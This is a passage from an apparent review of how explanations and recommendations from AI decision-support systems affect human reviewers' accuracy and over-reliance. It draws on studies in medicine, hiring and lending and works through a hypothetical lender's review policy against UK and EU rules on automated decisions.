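Explanations might help clinicians more than they help people recruited online, because clinicians have information about a case that the system may lack. Several experiments measured the effect of a prediction separately from the further effect of a computed explanation. Jabbour, Sjoding, Wiens and colleagues published one in *JAMA* in 2023, and the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes it. Another, with 35 neurosurgeons and 25 MRI scans, appears in a review of 51 studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026). A group that studies melanoma diagnosis reported two more, in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) and *Dermatologist-like explainable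 AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025).

| Clinicians and model | Accuracy alone | With predictions | With predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians, ordinary model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Hospital clinicians, biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Dermatology, 2024 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
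| Dermatology, 2025 | not part of the comparison | 79.9% | 82.7% |

Wherever there is a baseline, the prediction moved accuracy much more than the explanation did.

The *JAMA* trial is the most relevant to oversight because the researchers deliberately included a bad model. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were to be the cause. Each clinician saw three cases with an ordinary model and three with a systematically biased one. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map for each prediction.

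The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The heat maps therefore recovered about a fifth of the loss, but this may be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points. A useful effect of five or six points also remains possible. But regulators who expect heat maps to protect patients from a biased model would be relying on an effect that a fairly large trial did not detect.

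Heat maps improved the neurosurgeons' accuracy by 0.8 percentage points beyond the gain from predictions alone, or about seven more correct answers in 875 if every surgeon read every scan. Ud Din and colleagues also report that 31% of the changes prompted by the explanations were wrong. Reviewers can still benefit overall if most of their changes are improvements, but 31% is a lot of new errors for a small benefit.

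The dermatology experiments tested a more detailed explanation than a heat map. The model named any established signs of melanoma it detected, such as thick branched lines, and outlined them on the image.

In the 2024 experiment, 116 clinicians saw predictions first and explanations in a later phase. The explanations raised their accuracy by less than one percentage point, which was not significant (P = 0.34). The clinicians became clearly more confident in their own diagnoses, by about 12%, and their trust in the system rose by about 18%. They also agreed with the model more often, including when it was wrong. They followed 63% of wrong predictions without explanations and 67.9% with them, so *c* in the formula fell from 37% to about 32%, although this change could also be due to chance.

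In the 2025 experiment, explanations did improve accuracy. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, and explanations raised their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) by 2.8 points (P = 0.013). Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Chanda and colleagues offer several reasons why the result differed from the earlier one. The new model was more accurate, at 86.5% on its internal test set instead of 81%. Participants only had to give a diagnosis, while earlier participants also had to rate their confidence and trust. They also saw only the explanation in which the model was most confident, while earlier participants saw all of them, including doubtful ones.

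The experiment can't isolate the last reason, which is the most interesting one for people who design explanations. Every dermatologist saw the same images twice, first without explanations and then with them, so the second look alone might have helped. The researchers consider this unlikely because studies of radiologists suggest that doctors remember few of the images they have seen. Accuracy could also have risen because dermatologists followed a fairly accurate model slightly more often, whether or not the explanations helped them catch its errors. In the cases from the eye-tracking analysis, they agreed with the model about 86% of the time without explanations and 87% with them. Half the images showed melanomas, whereas most moles seen in a clinic are harmless.

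Other recent experiments show how much the results depend on which recommendations the researchers include. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed 94 radiographers and students heat maps and then diagnoses from a model that had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. With a model that poor, *c* / *w* only has to exceed 1.33. Even so, the feedback helped except when the model was wrong and, for students, when the patient had an injury or disease. Those are the cases for which a hospital would want a reviewer. At the other extreme, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants saw only correct advice. That experiment can reveal a change in *w* but nothing about *c*, since there were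 no errors to correct.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports the most impressive result. Three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw heat maps, and they read the scans about 25% faster. But the gain could have come from the small number of radiologists, from their reading the same scans a second time, or from the heat maps also marking possible tumours the model had detected. Ud Din and colleagues rate every study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias.

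Their review offers weak evidence that the type of explanation matters. In several studies, explanations based on examples or medical concepts went along with both better decisions and better ratings. Attributions such as heat maps more often improved clinicians' opinion of the system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence "methodologically fragile", and the two dermatology experiments support that caution, because both used medical concepts but their results conflict. Results were also mixed for Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists, who benefited from step-by-step text but were no better at resisting wrong advice.

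### Recruiters and bankers

There is less evidence about professionals in the invented lender's line of work. The largest experiment comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a case study of human oversight in lending and hiring. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations that the researchers had made either fair or biased. Some participants also took part in interviews and workshops.

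The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) found that the professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. This result concerns oversight rather than explanations, but it shows the behaviour that explanations would have to change. If reviewers override wrong recommendations no more often than right ones, *c* equals *w* and the ratio is 1. Review then lowers the accuracy of any model that is right more than half the time. The comparison is loose, because the experiment contrasted two kinds of system rather than right and wrong recommendations, and a biased system can still be right about many applicants. Still, the result suggests that reviewers can't reliably tell from professional experience alone which kind of system they are dealing with.

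### Explanations that let a reviewer check the answer

These effects may be modest partly because people hardly look at explanations. Spillner and colleagues asked 283 people to predict whether university students would drop out, with advice from a system that was right in 11 of 15 cases. To test attention, some explanations contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants shown this instruction missed it. All of them had already given the answer that the system then recommended, so they had little reason to read on. Participants' accuracy still rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the advice, almost exactly the system's own 73%. People can get most of a system's benefit by following its advice, and an explanation has to provide something beyond that.

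In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify that the recommendation is correct. Their clearest example is a maze. If a system reports only that there is a way through, a person has to solve the maze herself to check. If the system also draws the path, she can see in seconds whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to problems in computer science that are hard to solve but whose solutions are easy to check. A path that crosses a wall shows that the system made a mistake, but the maze may still have another way through.

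Unlike the path, a feature attribution describes how the model arrived at its answer. A reviewer who learns that debt contributed 0.225 to the risk still doesn't know whether the applicant will repay. She may feel confirmed if the attribution fits her expectations, and if it doesn't, she may find it easier to explain away the difference than to reject the recommendation. In both cases she agrees more often, whether the recommendation is right or wrong. Fok and Weld call faithfulness largely irrelevant to this kind of decision, though they accept that faithful explanations may be useful for finding faults in a model. An applicant's legal right to a true account is a separate matter.

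"In Search of Verifiability" argues that explanations help people who use a system's advice only when they let people verify that advice. The paper draws on 29 tasks from earlier studies and judges that explanations allowed verification in only five, including mazes and trivia questions. In all five, people with the system did better than either people or the system alone. In 21 of the other 24, including a lending task with feature attributions, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but showing predictions and confidence scores without explanations had the same effect.

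The pattern calls for caution because Fok and Weld already had the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and they considered only five tasks. The tasks also differ in other ways. For example, anyone can see the answer to a maze, but nobody can yet check whether a defendant will reoffend. Still, the account helps explain results it was not based on. Kim and colleagues found that links to sources, which people can check, lowered agreement with wrong answers. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025), people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. On some tasks, both they and the system were wrong at first, and seeing the explanation for the system's wrong prediction moved their judgment to the right answer. An explanation can do this when it exposes a bad argument, but not when it only makes the system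 look competent.

The account also fits the dermatology results better than it first seems to. A dermatologist can look at the outlined area and check whether the branched lines are there. But some harmless moles resemble melanomas, so finding the lines does not confirm the diagnosis. Fok and Weld describe verifiability as a matter of degree. An explanation of this kind would be partly verifiable, so a small gain in one experiment and none in another would not be surprising.

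An explanation can help the lender's reviewers verify the facts behind a prediction, but not the prediction that someone will default next year. Suppose 45 of the 150 weekly errors come from facts that the documents contradict, such as a misread payslip or another person's missed payment, and the rest come from applicants whose future was hard to predict. If explanations point reviewers to the relevant document, and they override only when it contradicts the file and correcting the figure changes the recommendation, they could correct up to 30% of the errors while overturning almost no right answers, for a total of nearly 895 right decisions. The reviewers who corrected 60% of errors and overturned 10% of right answers ended up with only 855, because most recommendations were right to begin with and overturning even a tenth of those cancelled most of the gain.

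### Did participants know enough to decide well?

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that an experiment can show that people decide badly only if it gives participants enough information to identify the best decision in principle. They examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021, and this requirement applied to 39. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only ten had given participants enough information, three of them only in some conditions.

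Their main example is an imagined experiment in which participants decide whether to book a flight with advice from a model that predicts delays. The researchers tell participants that the model is 80% accurate and show its confidence, but don't tell them how common delays are or exactly what the confidence figure means. Participants who also see explanations follow more wrong advice, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. But with this information, even a perfectly rational participant could only guess how likely each flight was to be late, and different participants would guess differently.

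The objection goes deeper than missing instructions, because a good decision can have a bad outcome. In one version of the example, booking a flight earns 0.5 if it is on time and costs 1 if it is late. Not booking costs 0.5 if the flight is on time and earns 0.8 if it is late. If the probability of a delay is *q*, booking is the better choice when

0.5(1 − *q*) − *q* > −0.5(1 − *q*) + 0.8*q*

which holds when *q* is below about 0.36. Someone who books a flight with a 30% chance of delay has decided correctly, even if the flight turns out to be late. Most measures of over-reliance would count this as an error. Fok and Weld make a similar distinction between outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the advice was right, and strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether following it was sensible.

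A *c* of 100% is therefore usually out of reach. If nothing in the file or the explanation distinguishes the lender's 150 wrong recommendations from its 850 right ones, a reviewer can do no better than follow all 1,000. Her over-reliance would then be 100%, even though she had made the best use of the information she had. Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend comparing people with the best result that anyone could achieve with the same information. Researchers who worked out that result before an experiment could also find out whether their explanation contains anything that would help an ideal user. If it doesn't, there is little point in testing it on real users.

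Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomised experiment can still show that one condition led to more accurate decisions than another. The *JAMA* comparison of clinicians with and without heat maps therefore survives their criticism, as does any similar comparison in which explanations failed to raise accuracy. But many experiments can't support the further claim that participants were irrational or lazy. The results are also difficult to apply, because a participant who doesn't know how often the system is wrong may use an explanation differently from a trained reviewer who does. The direction of that difference is hard to predict.

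Hullman and colleagues describe four ways a decision can fall short of the best one, and the lender would need a different remedy for each. A reviewer may start with the wrong idea of how often the model errs. She may misread the explanation, for instance by taking a SHAP value of zero to mean that debt didn't matter. She may read it correctly but give it too much or too little weight. Or she may judge the probabilities well and still choose the wrong action, because nobody has told her what the lender wants to avoid.

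A better explanation might help with the second and third. The lender can deal with much of the first and last by telling its reviewers that about 15% of recommendations are wrong and how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. If both kinds are equally bad, a reviewer should override a recommendation only when she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong refusal does three times as much harm as a wrong approval, she should override a refusal whenever she thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that the applicant would repay.

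## How limited time affects the use of explanations

To weigh the harm of a wrong refusal, a reviewer must first consider whether the refusal might be wrong, which takes time. Reading an explanation takes additional time, so an explanation saves time only if it lets her check the recommendation faster than she could by working through the file alone.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is often a choice rather than an unavoidable bias. People can work on the task, either by solving it alone or by verifying the system's answer, or they can accept the answer at almost no effort. They tend to check when checking is cheap compared with deciding alone and when enough is at stake. Put simply, checking pays if

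*q* × *s* × *B* > *k*

where *q* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *s* is the chance that a check would reveal this, *B* is what catching an error is worth to the reviewer, and *k* is the time and effort the check costs her. Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches 40% of errors. With a model that is wrong 15% of the time, the reviewer spends about 33 minutes for each error she catches. With a model that is wrong 5% of the time, she spends 100.

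Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people, using mazes. Fok and Weld think maze solving is one of the few tasks in which explanations let people check an answer. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated system picked the right one 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which ran through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, participants followed wrong answers about equally often with and without the path. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, the path reduced over-reliance and made participants more accurate. Solving a small maze takes little effort, so the path saves little. The researchers had expected it to help in the 25 by 25 mazes too, and suspect these were not hard enough.

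Whether an explanation reduced over-reliance also depended on its form. When the researchers wrote the same path out in words ("left, up, right"), over-reliance was no lower than with no explanation, presumably because participants had to trace the path square by square. When they coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version. In the hardest mazes, participants also followed fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

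In the last study, participants could earn 100 credits by doing a maze without an explanation, or fewer credits by doing it with one. They gave up about 17 credits more for an explanation in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one. This supports the idea that people value explanations for the effort they save.

It is less clear how much of this applies to lending. The explanations in the mazes were perfect and easy to check, whereas a reviewer who reads a SHAP chart spends *k* but may hardly increase *s*. A link from the income figure to the payslip could both lower *k* and raise *s*.

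### Decisions against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked people to prescribe medicines to sick aliens by following sets of rules. A simulated system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, always with a short explanation. Some participants saw this advice immediately, and others saw it only after making their own decision. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between blocks with no timer and blocks with a 60-second timer for each alien.

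| Advice | Timer | Average score | Seconds per alien | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.58 | 63 | – |
| None | Yes | 0.59 | 41 | – |
| Shown first | No | 0.74 | 48 | 51% |
| Shown first | Yes | 0.72 | 39 | 56% |
| Shown after own decision | No | 0.75 | 65 | 37% |
| Shown after own decision | Yes | 0.75 | 56 | 42% |

A perfect score is 1. Over-reliance here includes following advice that recommends an inferior medicine. The rise from 51% to 56% could be due to chance (P = 0.13). The design also made the comparison less clear, because people who had worked under the timer kept hurrying after it disappeared.

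Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 316 people, who worked either with a timer throughout or with no timer. In this experiment, time pressure clearly increased over-reliance on advice shown before participants made their own decision (P = 0.008). Under pressure, participants were also faster with this advice than with advice shown after their decision, and about equally accurate. An employer that measured only speed and accuracy would prefer to show the advice first, even though its staff would follow more of the bad advice.

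In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a system's estimates. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The system improved the experts' performance overall and reduced the effect of the time limit. The experts abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong suggestion at a rate of about 7%. They did so no more often under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth when they were rushed.

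A pathologist can move partway towards a bad suggestion, whereas a loan reviewer either accepts the recommendation or overrides it, so it is unclear whether the lender's reviewers would make more mistakes under time pressure or only feel less sure of their decisions. Rosbach and colleagues cite some earlier studies that found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others that found less. More experienced pathologists relied on the system less.

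### Making people think before they agree

If people skip the check because it is easier to accept a recommendation, designers can make accepting it harder. Medicine has long used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose, and psychologists call these tools cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on people who received recommendations with explanations. One group had to decide alone before seeing the recommendation, another had to wait 30 seconds for it, and a third had to click a button to ask for it.

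The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated system picked out the right ingredient 75% of the time.

| Result | No system | Explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the system was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
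| Followed the system when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Participants in the forcing groups caught many more errors, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, so they must also have rejected more of the correct suggestions. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, which implies that these groups did about five percentage points worse on the correct ones. This is a rough estimate from averages, but the loss matters for a more accurate system, where more of the suggestions are correct. If the lender's reviewers changed by the same amounts, they would correct just under 30 more errors a week but wrongly reject just over 40 more correct recommendations.

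Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex than explanations shown immediately. They trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, but not significantly. People who trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a lender that chooses the interface its reviewers prefer may choose badly.

Forcing seemed to help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking hard. When the system was wrong, forcing raised the share of tasks that people high in this trait got entirely right from 2% to 11%. The increase for people low in it, from 3% to 6%, was not significant. But both groups got much better at picking the right ingredient, so the gap between them is narrower than the whole-task figures suggest.

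Later studies give less reason for optimism. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the system's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six kinds of support for meal decisions in diabetes. Showing the system's confidence improved accuracy, but asking participants reflective questions or having them enter their own confidence did not. With only 18 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

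A 30-second delay on each of the lender's 1,000 weekly cases would also take up 500 minutes a week, a sixth of the reviewers' time, unless they read the file while they waited. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the recommendation would add less time if they already form a view by then, but three minutes may not be enough to form one.

### Higher stakes and shorter explanations

If the cost-benefit account is right, people should rely on a system more carefully when mistakes matter more. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) tested this with 52 people who diagnosed a bone disease in invented creatures, using a system that was right in 28 of 40 cases. One group read that the disease was mild, and its members could earn a £1.50 bonus. The other group read that the disease was life-threatening, and its members could earn £4.50 but had to be more accurate to get it.

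The group with more at stake took longer over each diagnosis, as the account predicts, but followed more wrong recommendations and was no more accurate overall. Johnson suggests that participants who could not verify their own judgment may have deferred to the system under pressure. That would make the result consistent with the one from the mazes, where extra effort reliably exposed a wrong answer. In the inequality, raising *B* has little effect if *s* is close to zero. But the experiment was small, and both groups rated the task as equally important, so the stakes may not have felt very different to them.

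Many of the lender's cases are probably more like the creature task than the maze task. Telling reviewers that a family could lose its home because of a wrong refusal might make them read for longer without helping them see which refusals are wrong.

Making explanations quicker to read might help more than increasing reviewers' motivation. An obvious way to do this is to show only part of an explanation and leave the reviewer to work out the rest. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but not as much as complete solutions did. A partial explanation would therefore have to save a lot of time to be worth choosing over a complete one. Changing the layout may be a better way to save time. *Less or More* (2025) reports a study of explanations for very small screens, in which structured explanations added less than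 half as much time as unstructured ones.

Showing explanations only on request saves time on every case where the reviewer doesn't ask for one. In the meal experiment, this worked about as well as the other two forcing designs. But reviewers have to know when to ask. Spillner and colleagues found that people paid more attention to an explanation when the system's suggestion surprised them. A reviewer who asks only when she is surprised will miss the cases where she and the model make the same mistake.

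People can also rely more on help that appears only sometimes. In the second alien experiment, people without a timer relied more on bad advice shown first if they received that kind of advice on only some of the puzzles.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes offering supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, to try to reduce under-reliance without an equal rise in over-reliance. The lender could show the reasons for a recommendation when a reviewer is about to override it. This could prevent mistaken overrides, because many of the recommendations that reviewers overturn are right. But it would also discourage some of the overrides that the lender employs reviewers to make.

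### Recruiters and hiring managers at work

The 181 recruiters who put in less effort and did worse with a more accurate system had only about 80 seconds per application. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired them for an hour each and gave them 44 applications for a software job. They had to select candidates on mathematical ability alone. Dell'Acqua could score their choices because the applications used data from an international survey that had measured people's numeracy. He randomly assigned the recruiters to a system that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, a perfect one or none, and told them how accurate their system was. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

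The well-known finding that recruiters were less accurate with the 85% system than with the 75% system depends on how accuracy is measured. The difference was significant on a ten-point scale that took account of the recruiters' confidence, but not when Dell'Acqua counted right and wrong decisions. On average, recruiters with either system did better than those with no AI. A popular book quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*, wrongly reports that recruiters with the 85% system did worse than those with no AI.

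Dell'Acqua explains the drop in effort with a formal model, which a simplified example can illustrate. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and careful reading always leads to one but takes effort that she values at 0.10. If the system is right 85% of the time, following it blindly is worth 0.85 and reading is worth 0.90, so she reads and gets every case right. If the system improves to 92%, following it is worth 0.92, so she stops reading and the share of cases she gets right falls from 100% to 92%.

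The recruiter's choice in this example is sensible for her, because she puts in all the effort of reading while the employer and the candidates bear most of the harm from her mistakes. Real recruiters make some mistakes even when they read carefully, so a better system will often still lead to better decisions. A lender could respond by paying reviewers for the errors they catch or by making each check take less effort, but it shouldn't respond by buying a worse model.

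Real hiring managers save effort in a similar way. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its 2026 inquiry into automated recruitment, most employers thought that their software only supported decisions that people made. But the ICO frequently saw signs that hiring managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates. In one case study, a manager was trained to review every score but concentrated on "green" candidates, reviewed some "amber" ones and only glanced at "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked the button to reject them.

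A busy manager has good reason to read green applications closely and only glance at red ones, because a green application helps to fill the job and reading a red one will usually confirm the rejection. But a good candidate with a red score needs the review most, and has no way of knowing how brief it was.

### The lender's 3,000 minutes

Reviewers already ration their attention, so the lender could decide which cases get the most. If the model produces a confidence score for each recommendation, the lender could allot twelve minutes to each of the 200 cases with the lowest scores and 45 seconds to each of the other 800. This would take 2,400 + 600 = 3,000 minutes, the same as three minutes for every case.

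All the rates in this comparison are assumptions. With three minutes per case, reviewers correct 40% of the errors and overturn 10% of the right recommendations. Under selective review, they examine only the 200 uncertain cases, which contain 90 of the 150 errors, and have twelve minutes for each. They correct 70% of those 90 errors and overturn 10% of the 110 right recommendations. The other 800 recommendations all stand.

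| Use of the reviewers' time | Errors corrected | Right recommendations overturned | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (follow the model) | 0 | 0 | 850 |
| Three minutes on every case | 60 | 85 | 825 |
| Twelve minutes on 200 cases, 45 seconds on 800 | 63 | 11 | 902 |

Selective review corrects only three more errors than uniform review, and nearly all of its advantage comes from overturning fewer right recommendations. By the accuracy formula, reviewers improve on the model in the uncertain group if they are more than 110/90, or about 1.2, times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. In the larger group, they would have to be more than 740/60, or about 12, times as likely. Reviewers who correct 70% of wrong recommendations and overturn 10% of right ones are only 7 times as likely, so they would reduce accuracy in the larger group even with twelve minutes for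 every case.

Selecting the cases contributes more to the improvement than the extra time does. If the reviewers still corrected only 40% of the errors in the uncertain group with twelve minutes instead of three, the lender would make 875 right decisions. Selection therefore accounts for 50 of the 77 additional right decisions, and the longer review for 27.

*Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024) proposes designing explanations to suit the user's expertise, the level of risk and the time available. A reviewer with twelve minutes could follow links to bank statements and test changes to doubtful figures. With 45 seconds, she might only have time to read one line and look for an obvious mistake.

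### The conflict with the law

The plan that produces the most correct decisions leaves 800 people a week with a review that may not count as meaningful human involvement. The ICO sets no minimum review time, but a reviewer who confirms 800 recommendations in a row at 45 seconds each closely resembles the manager with the red candidates. The ICO says that meaningful involvement must apply to every candidate, and although it was writing about recruitment, the same legal test applies to loans. The lender also could not argue that its staff had carefully designed the rule that sorts the cases. In the ICO's view, human work on designing and configuring a system is not enough, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person.

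Uniform review is more likely to count as lawful human involvement, although even three minutes may be too short. Under these assumptions, it also leads to 77 more wrong decisions a week. A lender that tries to meet the legal test through uniform review would therefore harm some of the applicants the test is meant to protect.

In the UK, the lender can avoid much of this conflict by admitting that the 800 decisions are automated and providing the safeguards the law then requires, including human intervention on request. The 45-second reviews corrected nothing in the example, so the lender could drop them and save 600 minutes. If 40 of the 800 applicants contested the result, a twelve-minute review for each would take 480 minutes. These reviews would go to people who think the model is wrong about them and may have evidence, although some wrongly refused applicants will not complain.

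An EU lender has less freedom, because the GDPR allows solely automated decisions of this kind only under certain exceptions. If none applies, the lender has to give all 1,000 cases a real review, and would need more reviewers or fewer cases to do so.

### Whether the model knows when it is unsure

The figure of 902 depends mainly on how many errors the lender can steer into the group that gets the long review. If that group contains *E* errors and the other rates stay the same, the lender makes

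850 + 0.7*E* − 0.1(200 − *E*) = 830 + 0.8*E*

right decisions. With 90 errors the total is 902. If the model's uncertainty were useless and the 200 cases were in effect a random sample, they would contain about 30 errors, and the total would be 854. Below 25 errors, the lender would do better to follow the model every time.

A system's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that recommendations made with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten. In the example, a calibrated model's confidence would average 55% for the 200 cases and 92.5% for the 800. The lender could then estimate how many errors it was leaving uncorrected. But calibration alone is not enough. If a model reported 85% confidence for every applicant, it would be perfectly calibrated overall, but the lender could not use its confidence to choose among them.

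A model's overconfidence is particularly dangerous because it affects reviewers as well as how applications are sorted. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people each decided on eight loan applications. When the system displayed high confidence, participants relied on it more and found the task less demanding. This is a good way to save effort if the confidence is justified, but a model that still rates a broker's customers as risky after a fraud has ended may be wrong about all of them with high confidence. Their applications would go into the group of 800, and a reviewer who saw one would also see a reassuringly high confidence score.

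Even in well-chosen cases, twelve minutes of review may not help much, because nobody could predict some applicants' futures. The 70% figure may therefore be too optimistic, but the plan would still work at a much lower rate. If reviewers corrected only 30% of the errors in the uncertain group and overturned no more than 10% of the right recommendations, the lender would make 866 right decisions. Reviewers may overturn more than 10%, however, if they know that every case they see is doubtful.

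The lender can check the calibration of approvals by seeing whether 90% of the loans the model approved with 90% confidence were repaid. It cannot check refusals this way, so it could be leaving wrong refusals in the group of 800 for years without knowing how many there are.

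## How overseers learn from explanations

A lender that doesn't know which of its refusals were wrong can't tell its reviewers, so they have little chance to get better at spotting wrong refusals. They might still learn from the explanations they read, depending on what they need to learn. A reviewer can learn about the task, for example that a freelancer whose income varies a lot from month to month isn't necessarily a bad risk. She can learn how the system behaves, for example that a missed payment raises its estimate of risk more than high debt does. She can also learn when to trust the system over her own judgment. It may, for example, assess salaried applicants better than she does and self-employed applicants worse.

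Overseers can learn about the model, about the task, and about when to trust the model, but progress in one doesn't guarantee progress in the others. A reviewer who could predict the model's score for every file would not know from that alone which scores were wrong. To learn when to trust the model, she has to compare its mistakes with her own, which requires knowing the right answers. Most explanations describe the system, and some also contain facts about the task, but she can't learn from any of them how good her own judgment is.

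### Reading explanations and working with them

*Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI* (Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty, 2023) summarises research which found that people often learn more from producing an explanation than from receiving one. A reviewer who has to write down why an applicant might default must connect the debts to the income herself. If she only reads "high debt: 0.225", she can accept it without making that connection.

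Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether people pick up knowledge from a system's help while they use it, which researchers call incidental learning. Participants looked at pairs of meals and chose the one with more of a nutrient such as fat. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Every fact came up in three questions, one before any help, one with help and one afterwards. The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that people achieved:

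gain = (score afterwards − score before) / (1 − score before)

Someone who went from 50% to 60% would have a gain of 0.2. (If the score fell, they divided by the earlier score instead.)

In three experiments, a simulated assistant helped participants with questions in three ways. For comparison, the same participants answered other questions without the assistant. After answering some of these, they learned only whether they were right, and after others they also read an explanation.

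| Help from the assistant | Participants | Gain while helped | Gain afterwards | Gain afterwards, told only right or wrong | Gain afterwards, told right or wrong and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| The same, after an own first answer | 268 | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 221 | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

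All three kinds of help improved people's answers at the time. But people who saw a recommendation with its explanation learned no more than people who were told only "correct" or "not quite", even though the explanation contained the fact they needed. People did learn when the assistant gave them a fact, such as one about avocados, and left them to work out which meal to choose. A replication with a new sample confirmed this.

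The second row is surprising because deciding first was one of the designs that helped people catch more errors in the earlier meal experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who decide first may think harder about what they already know, but then accept or reject the system's answer without combining it with that knowledge. So a design that reduces over-reliance may not improve people's skill.

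The assistant in these experiments was always right, the decisions had no consequences, and the test of learning came within minutes. The screen also drew more attention to the explanation when there was no recommendation. People who enjoy thinking hard gained more from explanations alone (0.388) than people who don't (0.255). A lender would also find it hard to copy the successful design, because many explanations reveal the recommendation. For example, "The missed payment counted towards refusal" leaves the reviewer little to work out, while "The income figure comes from a single bank statement" would leave them to decide what follows from it.

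### Explanations that address a likely mistake

People who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened instead of something else they had in mind. A contrastive explanation answers that question. For example, a doctor who was about to prescribe one medicine may already know the merits of the medicine the system recommends and only need to know why it is better for this patient.

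It is difficult to know what the person had in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained a second model on the choices of unassisted people to predict the mistake a typical person would make. Their 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, who is 62, fairly inactive, and wants both muscle and flexibility. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates. Participants given the contrastive explanation read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates would do more for her flexibility.

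Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with a system that was right about 71% of the time, then five more alone. The percentages below account for how well people did at the start.

| Help during the 14 questions | Right answers afterwards | Followed the system when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
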